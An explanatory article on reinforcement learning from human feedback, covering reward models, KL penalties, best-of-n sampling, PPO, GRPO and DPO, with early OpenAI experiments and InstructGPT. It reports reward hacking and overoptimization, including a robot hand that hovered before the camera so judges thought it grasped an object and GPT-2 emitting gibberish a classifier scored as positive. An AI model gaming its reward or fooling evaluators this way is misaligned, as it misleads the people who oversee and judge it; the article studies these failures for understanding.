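# Reinforcement learning from reward models for language and image generators: the recipe and its known failures

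## What it means to train a generator on a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training programs that generate text or images when nobody can write down a formula for a good result. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first program, the generator, so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Most people first encountered a model trained this way in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with much of ChatGPT's success and treats it as one of several training stages for current language models. Developers of image generators have adopted the same idea.

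The reward model is the weak point. It approximates human judgment from a limited set of comparisons, and training against it reinforces any output it scores highly, including outputs it overrates by mistake.

### Generators, and why people compare outputs instead of grading them by formula

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities. The model therefore defines a conditional distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, and each response a user reads is one sample from it. An image generator also samples from a conditional distribution, so the prompt "a dog on a beach" can produce many different pictures. Training either kind of generator makes some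 outputs more likely and, since the probabilities must sum to one, others less likely.

For a few tasks, such as writing a program that must pass unit tests, a simple check can determine which responses should get more probability. Summarization has no such check, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked on it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* partly because they thought the quality of a summary was hard to quantify without human judges. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person, and they regarded it as a rough proxy for quality. The standard objective for training on human-written examples is also flawed, because it does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. Image quality is hard to check too. A formula can measure sharpness,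 and a detector can confirm that a picture contains a dog, but a dull or ugly picture can pass both checks.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In their running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The person judging preferred the second answer. That choice, together with the prompt and the two responses, is one item of preference data.

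Such labels are noisy. On a sample of summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. In one hard case, labelers compared two summaries of a post by a bride who dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother. The first covered more of her troubles but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

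### From comparisons to a score

To turn marks like these into something a generator can train on, developers need a rule that connects a numerical score to a choice between two responses. Nearly all of them start from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places in a line of paired-comparison models going back to the 1920s. Suppose every response has a hidden positive strength, and a response wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the two strengths. A response of strength 3 then beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Taking the logarithm of the strength as the score $r$ gives the form in common use:

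$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 between the scores gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number for a prompt and response together. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which a person preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser), the loss is

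$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the winner of a pair scores 1 point higher than the loser, the model assigns the actual choice a probability of 0.73, so the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the loser scores 1 point higher, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31. The slope of the loss is also steeper in the second case (0.73 against 0.27), so a pair that the model ranks wrongly changes its scores more than a pair it ranks correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, identifies the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Applied to the bride's two summaries alone, with their four votes to three, it would settle on a gap of $\log(4/3)$, about 0.29, which puts the first summary only slightly ahead.

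Only differences in score carry meaning. Adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. Researchers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A reward of 4.2 is uninformative without other scores to compare it with, and two reward models may give quite different scores to equally good text. The comparisons also do not determine how scores relate across prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a piece of tax advice scores 1, the comparison data alone do not show that the poem is better.

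*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number can represent them, only the difference between two such numbers matters, and judgments are independent of one another and of who is judging. Real judgments often violate these assumptions. Two summaries can differ in both accuracy and coverage, for example, and a single score has to fix how much each counts. The model also hides disagreement between groups. If half the labelers strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the best-fitting difference in score between short and long answers is zero, exactly as it would be if nobody cared about length.

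### Measuring how far a generator has moved

Once there is a score, one can push the generator towards it, and it becomes useful to know how far the push has gone. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the trained generator $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

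To estimate the KL divergence, we sample many responses from the trained generator, divide each response's probability under that generator by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. For text, the logarithm for a response is a sum over its tokens, so small shifts at each token can add up to a large divergence over a long response.

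Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which the reference model gives equally often, and the trained generator gives the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51. KL divergence is not a true distance because of this asymmetry, although Lambert notes that practitioners routinely call it one. In the direction given here, it grows very large when the trained generator often produces outputs that the reference model almost never would.

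OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives an intuitive way to understand the unit. If you sample from the reference model and keep only the responses in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping a subset that made up 37% of the reference model's responses, and 10 nats to one that made up about 1 in 22,000.

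Besides measuring the KL divergence, developers commonly subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training, with a coefficient usually written $\beta$. This KL penalty discourages large departures from the reference model. However, a low divergence doesn't guarantee good behavior. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observe that a small, targeted change can substantially alter what a model does while adding few nats of divergence, and that other changes increase the divergence without changing the reward.

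### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no training of the generator at all. Draw $n$ responses to the prompt, score each, and keep the highest. This is best-of-n sampling. Although the generator's parameters stay fixed, the responses that come out follow a new distribution, tilted towards high scores, and one can ask how far it lies from the original. The usual answer, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote, is

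$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94$, about 1.8 nats. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is $6.91 - 1.00$, about 5.9 nats.

The formula follows from how responses rank. A response's rank $u$ is the share of the generator's ordinary output that scores below it, so the rank of a single random draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the winning draw $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Sampling only from the top $1/n$ of responses would give $\log n$. Best-of-n gives a slightly smaller value, by never more than 1 nat, because the winner sometimes ranks below the top $1/n$.

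Strictly, the formula is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, used a generator with just two equally likely outputs to disprove the claim that it is always exact. However many draws one takes from that generator, selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula already gives 1.8 at $n = 16$ and grows without limit. It overestimates because the same response can be drawn more than once. When every response is individually improbable and $n$ is not too large, repeats are rare and the formula is accurate. These conditions usually hold for a paragraph of text, but not for a yes-or-no answer. A later result, which Beirami and colleagues cite, extends the upper bound to generators with continuous outputs, such as the diffusion models that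 make pictures by removing noise step by step.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order selects the same response. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues more broadly that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, which makes the Bradley-Terry model one option among several. This is right for best-of-n but seems too strong for training with a KL penalty, where doubling every score would give the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

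The method's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. Each doubling of $n$ doubles the number of responses to generate but adds at most about 0.7 nats. OpenAI estimated that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws per prompt. Reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), instead changes the generator itself, so that one draw is enough afterwards and the distribution can move much further.

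### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

Best-of-n does very well when measured by the reward model that selects its outputs. Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate against an ordinary draw can reach but not exceed $n/(n+1)$, which is 94% for $n = 16$. People might not prefer its outputs that often, so researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that selection or training actually uses, from the gold reward, which is the standard the proxy should approximate. Ideally the gold reward would be careful human judgment, but that is slow and costly to collect, so many experiments use a larger reward model instead, as Gao and colleagues did. Even human judgment is a stand-in, because, as Lambert notes, the method assumes that the choices of paid labelers in a controlled setting reflect what the eventual users want.

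A proxy can agree well with the gold reward on ordinary responses but mislead when someone selects strongly for high proxy scores. The top-scoring response among 1,000 is likely to be good, but the reward model is also likely to overrate it, since errors in a response's favor help it reach the top. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers have since sorted the effect into several kinds, according to why the measure fails.

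Three terms describe the failures of reward-model training. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward through features that do not make the response better. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower the gold reward. Mode collapse occurs when a generator's outputs concentrate on a few of the many good responses.

Reward hacking, overoptimization and mode collapse can all happen to a street musician who judges each day by the coins in the hat. At first the coins are a fair guide, and following them leads to better songs and a better corner. Then the musician discovers that blocking the pavement and staring at passers-by also brings in money, which is reward hacking. If the musician then puts more effort into staring, and the coins keep rising while the playing gets worse, that is overoptimization. The musician may also play one song all day because it earns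 slightly more than the other forty. This is mode collapse, which the shopkeeper across the street would notice but a passer-by, who hears one good song, would not.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized generator does improve on the proxy, even for new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong measure.

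Reward hacking has been harder to define. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and called a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over all possible policies, a proxy meets this condition only if it is a rescaling of the true reward or if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives a generator nothing to learn from. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some starting policy, which excludes scores that were never sensible measures, and hacking has occurred when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy achieved. Under this definition, passing the peak in gold reward, which counts as overoptimization, does not count as hacking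 if the generator still does better than the model it started from.

Unlike the other two failures, mode collapse can occur even when the reward model has no errors. A generator's average reward is highest when it always produces the single top-scoring response, even if a hundred others score almost as high and people would be glad to see any of them. Scoring responses one at a time cannot reveal the loss of variety, because each response is still good on its own.

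## The first experiments with text, 2017 to 2020

Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots before they tried it on long passages of text. Training required hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to watch and grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the behavior and trained a reward model to score the rest.

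### Comparing video clips

Their system ran three processes at once. An agent, the program that plays the game or moves the robot, acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward predicted by the reward model. The software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior, and a person marked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then trained on the updated scores.

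The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula and scored a clip as the sum of the rewards predicted at each moment in it. The team assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

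The researchers tested the system on tasks with a known reward, such as a game's score, which they hid from the agent and used only for evaluation. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but on the driving game Enduro it beat the comparable agent trained on the real score, because labelers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Each comparison took a few seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of judging. According to OpenAI's post on the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a reward formula that they spent two hours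 writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip.

In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so they kept the ball in play indefinitely. This happened when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The early clips covered too little of the game, so the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and as the agent changed, it reached situations the reward model had never seen. Labeling mistakes were not the cause, because the comparisons came from the game's true score. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

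OpenAI's post described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the people judging the video approved. More feedback would probably not have helped, because the labels themselves were wrong. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The fix depended on someone noticing the trick and knowing what information the judges lacked.

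### GPT-2 and the KL penalty

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They chose four tasks. In two, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, and labelers picked the most cheerful continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. Labelers saw four outputs at a time and chose the best. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the outputs changed. Florian Böhm and colleagues did similar work on news summaries at about the same time.

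Starting from a pretrained language model gave the generator fluent English, which reinforcement learning could then destroy. To prevent this, the team adopted a KL penalty, following work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. For each sampled response, training used the reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term preserves some variety and keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent, because the labelers judged only style.

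To show what happens without the penalty, the team trained GPT-2 using an automatic classifier of product reviews as the reward. GPT-2 soon produced the same string in response to quite different passages. The string included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated it 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for unpredictable output produced different gibberish, so randomness alone was no substitute for keeping the output close to natural language.

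The penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model but their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one is $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other at the optimum. That is 2.7 times for $\beta = 1$, but about 22,000 times for $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for news summaries. A one-point difference was not large, since the team had scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. Training stopped well short of the optimum. In a test with a smaller model, a sizable gap to the optimum remained after 2 million samples.

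Setting $\beta$ was awkward, because runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments the team therefore fixed a target divergence and let $\beta$ vary:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The target for cheerful text was 10 nats. If the measured divergence is 9 nats, the error is $-0.1$ and $\beta$ falls by 1%. If the divergence is 15 nats, the error is 0.5, which the formula caps at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. The controller makes runs comparable, but someone still has to choose the target.

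On the style tasks, labelers preferred the model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the original GPT-2 in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 gave no clear improvement.

### Summarizers that copied

Training the model to summarize took 60,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which looked suspiciously good. Some references were easy to beat. One Reddit user had summarized their own long post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". But a baseline that just copied the first three sentences of the source also beat the references, and labelers preferred it even to the trained model.

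The trained model had mostly learned to copy too. The table combines Ziegler and colleagues' accuracy checks with the figures in OpenAI's 2019 post about the project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. "Supervised" means trained to imitate the reference summaries.

| Generator | Reddit: sentences copied whole | Reddit: accurate summaries | News: sentences copied whole | News: accurate summaries |
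|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised, then human feedback | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article is usually still true. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so the model may have copied because it was the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI thought this was only part of the explanation. Labelers also wanted to work fast, and choosing whichever summary copied from the source was fast. The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. When choosing one of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with the labelers less than half the time and with each other about 60% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

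A more accurate reward model would not have fixed this problem, because it would have predicted the same labels more faithfully. Evaluation by the same labelers would not have revealed it either. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged the problem and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

They also reported that a code change had accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and with both signs flipped the model still wrote natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run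 had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop the line, so that any labeler could halt training.

The lesson that most influenced the next project was to collect comparisons in batches rather than throughout training. For summaries, the team had labelers judge fresh outputs throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended. Labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained only on comparisons of the original GPT-2's outputs for 64% of Reddit posts, according to the paper's results table (its introduction gives 71%). But a bug in any part of this system could break the whole run, and bad labels often went into the reward model before anyone caught them. Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, training the generator with the reward model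 frozen, and then starting again with samples from the new generator.

### Better labels, better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that overlapped heavily with Ziegler's, followed this plan on Reddit posts and put far more work into the labels. New labelers went through paid training, compared their answers with the researchers' and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The team dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they could easily have missed after reading it. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

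The dataset had 123,169 posts, and labelers made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The team kept only posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the judgments. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. They first trained each generator to imitate the reference summaries, then trained it against the reward model with PPO and a KL penalty.

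People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. This time copying does not explain the result. In the larger model's summaries, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the source post, compared with 49% for its supervised counterpart. The larger model also summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, though it had never trained on any itself.

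Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison with supervised training isn't quite fair. Their labelers had spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the team could not afford to collect a matching set of carefully written summaries for the supervised model to imitate. The reinforcement learning also took a lot of computing, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

### Optimizing too far

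The team then tested how strongly they could optimize against a reward model. They trained a series of generators against an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using different values of $\beta$, and had labelers compare the outputs with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and the summaries then got worse. With the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most extreme generator whose samples they published had moved 250 nats from its starting point, while their final models had moved 14 and 18.

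Some of the reward models' faults were visible without any optimization. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. The team also added "What should I do?" to summaries from a Reddit forum where people confess to embarrassing mistakes and are not asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, possibly because most of its training posts were about relationships, where such a question often belongs. The larger model usually scored that version lower, but it was worse than the smaller one at marking down a summary that repeated the post's title twice.

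Overoptimization also occurred with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. When the team used best-of-n sampling to select for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models, so the learned reward was the better target.

Developers could not determine where that limit lay from any of the available settings. When optimizing against the earlier reward model, halving $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19 nats. KL divergence was also an unreliable guide, because at the same average reward, PPO and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality even though PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points for each doubling of the data and 1.8 for each doubling of the model's size, but they had no way to calculate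 from that accuracy how much optimization was safe.

By 2020, researchers knew that the method could produce summaries people preferred to human-written ones, and that training too hard against the reward model would undo the gain. To find the point where further training made the summaries worse, they had to train several generators and pay people to judge the results. OpenAI extended the recipe to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022, and later that year Gao, Schulman and Hilton published formulas for how the gold reward rises and then falls.

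## The standard recipe for language models, 2022 to 2026

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the summarization recipe to any instruction a customer might type. They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. Most later developers have kept or rearranged these stages.

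### InstructGPT

For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that about 40 contractors had written to roughly 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. Nearly half of the customers' requests were for a new piece of text, such as a short story, and fewer than a fifth were questions or classification tasks. By the usual measure, the model began to overfit after one pass through the data, but OpenAI made 16 passes because further training still improved both human ratings and reward model scores.

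The team trained the reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response appeared in as many as eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting. The largest generator had 175 billion parameters, but the team used a reward model with only 6 billion because it saved computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

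Reinforcement learning used PPO on another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The supervised model served as the reference model for the KL penalty.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter supervised model about 73% of the time, a comparison that better isolates what the last two stages added. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

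Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but a reward model could score higher than that. If every pair of responses were equally hard to compare, this rate of agreement would imply that each labeler sided with the majority about 84% of the time, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time.

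Reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing in some ordinary next-word training on GPT-3's original data, which did not change labelers' preferences much. The training labels also did not quite match the team's own standard. The team cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, which labelers put first in the final evaluation, but during training labelers put helpfulness to the user first.

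### The objective and its best solution

The reinforcement learning stage maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the optimum follows in a few lines. Fix one prompt and define

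$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any generator $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

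The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best solution.

The table shows the optimum for a prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 10 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | under 0.01% |
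| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 0.01% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 99.99% |

As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the optimum approaches the reference model regardless of the reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response that the reference model can produce, which is one way that mode collapse can happen. Since a language model gives almost every string at least a tiny probability, that response could be gibberish that the reward model overrates.

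Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same algebra to avoid training a separate reward model. The equation for $r(y)$ gives the reward under which a particular generator would be optimal. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $\beta \log Z$ cancels, and the loss for a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ becomes $-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\big)$. This is the reward model's loss with the generator's own log-ratios in place of the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore call DPO a one-stage method. It takes little compute because the generator trains on stored pairs instead of producing new responses, but this also means that the generator gets no feedback on the responses it starts to produce as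 it changes.

### One step of PPO

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for text, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO moves toward $\pi^*$ through repeated small updates, each based on a fresh sample. One step goes as follows.

1. The generator writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the software stores the probability of every token. The generator as it stood at this moment is the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
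2. The reward model gives each finished response a single score.
3. The software charges each token a cost of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, using the token's probability under the generator and under the reference model. The last token also receives the reward model's score.
4. A second learned model, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the reward that actually followed, minus this prediction.
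5. The optimizer makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits. The value model also trains on the batch so that its next predictions are better.

Suppose a response has three tokens and scores 2.0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-ratios of the three tokens are 0.5, 0 and −0.2, so their rewards are −0.05, 0 and 2.02. If the value model predicted 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3 before each token, the advantages are 0.47, 0.22 and −0.28. PPO therefore makes the first two tokens more likely and the last one less likely, even though all three belong to the same response. (PPO also has two settings that discount and smooth these sums. The example sets both to 1, as the Chinese developer StepFun did for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).)

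The limits in the last step come from clipping. For each token, the optimizer tries to raise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 12%. With a negative advantage, it stops rewarding decreases at 8%. Taking the minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If the probability of the token with a positive advantage has fallen to 5%, the objective still pulls it back up.

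Clipping compares the generator with its state at the start of the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training. A generator could stay within the clipping range in every batch and still end up far from the reference model after a thousand batches.

### GRPO

PPO uses up to four large models: the generator, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The value model is typically as large as the generator and is trained alongside it. To eliminate the value model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO with its DeepSeekMath model in 2024. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), this change roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training.

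GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average as the prediction that the value model would have supplied. In the usual version, which *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) sets out, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

and every token in the response gets this same advantage. The clipped update then works as in PPO.

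Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, so the differences from it are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares average 3.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.87. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth response more likely and the first two less likely. The third gets no push either way, although a score of 3 could be the best in another group.

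Subtracting the group mean suits a reward model trained on comparisons because it removes the arbitrary offsets between the model's scores for different prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation is more questionable because small differences, which may be noise in the reward model, can then affect the generator as much as large ones. For example, rewards of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 would produce the same four advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. DeepSeek dropped the division for its later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and the Allen Institute for AI did the same for *Olmo 3* (2025).

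If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. This happens often when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, because the generator may solve an easy problem every time and never solve a hard one. The Olmo team discards these groups and samples new ones to keep the batch full.

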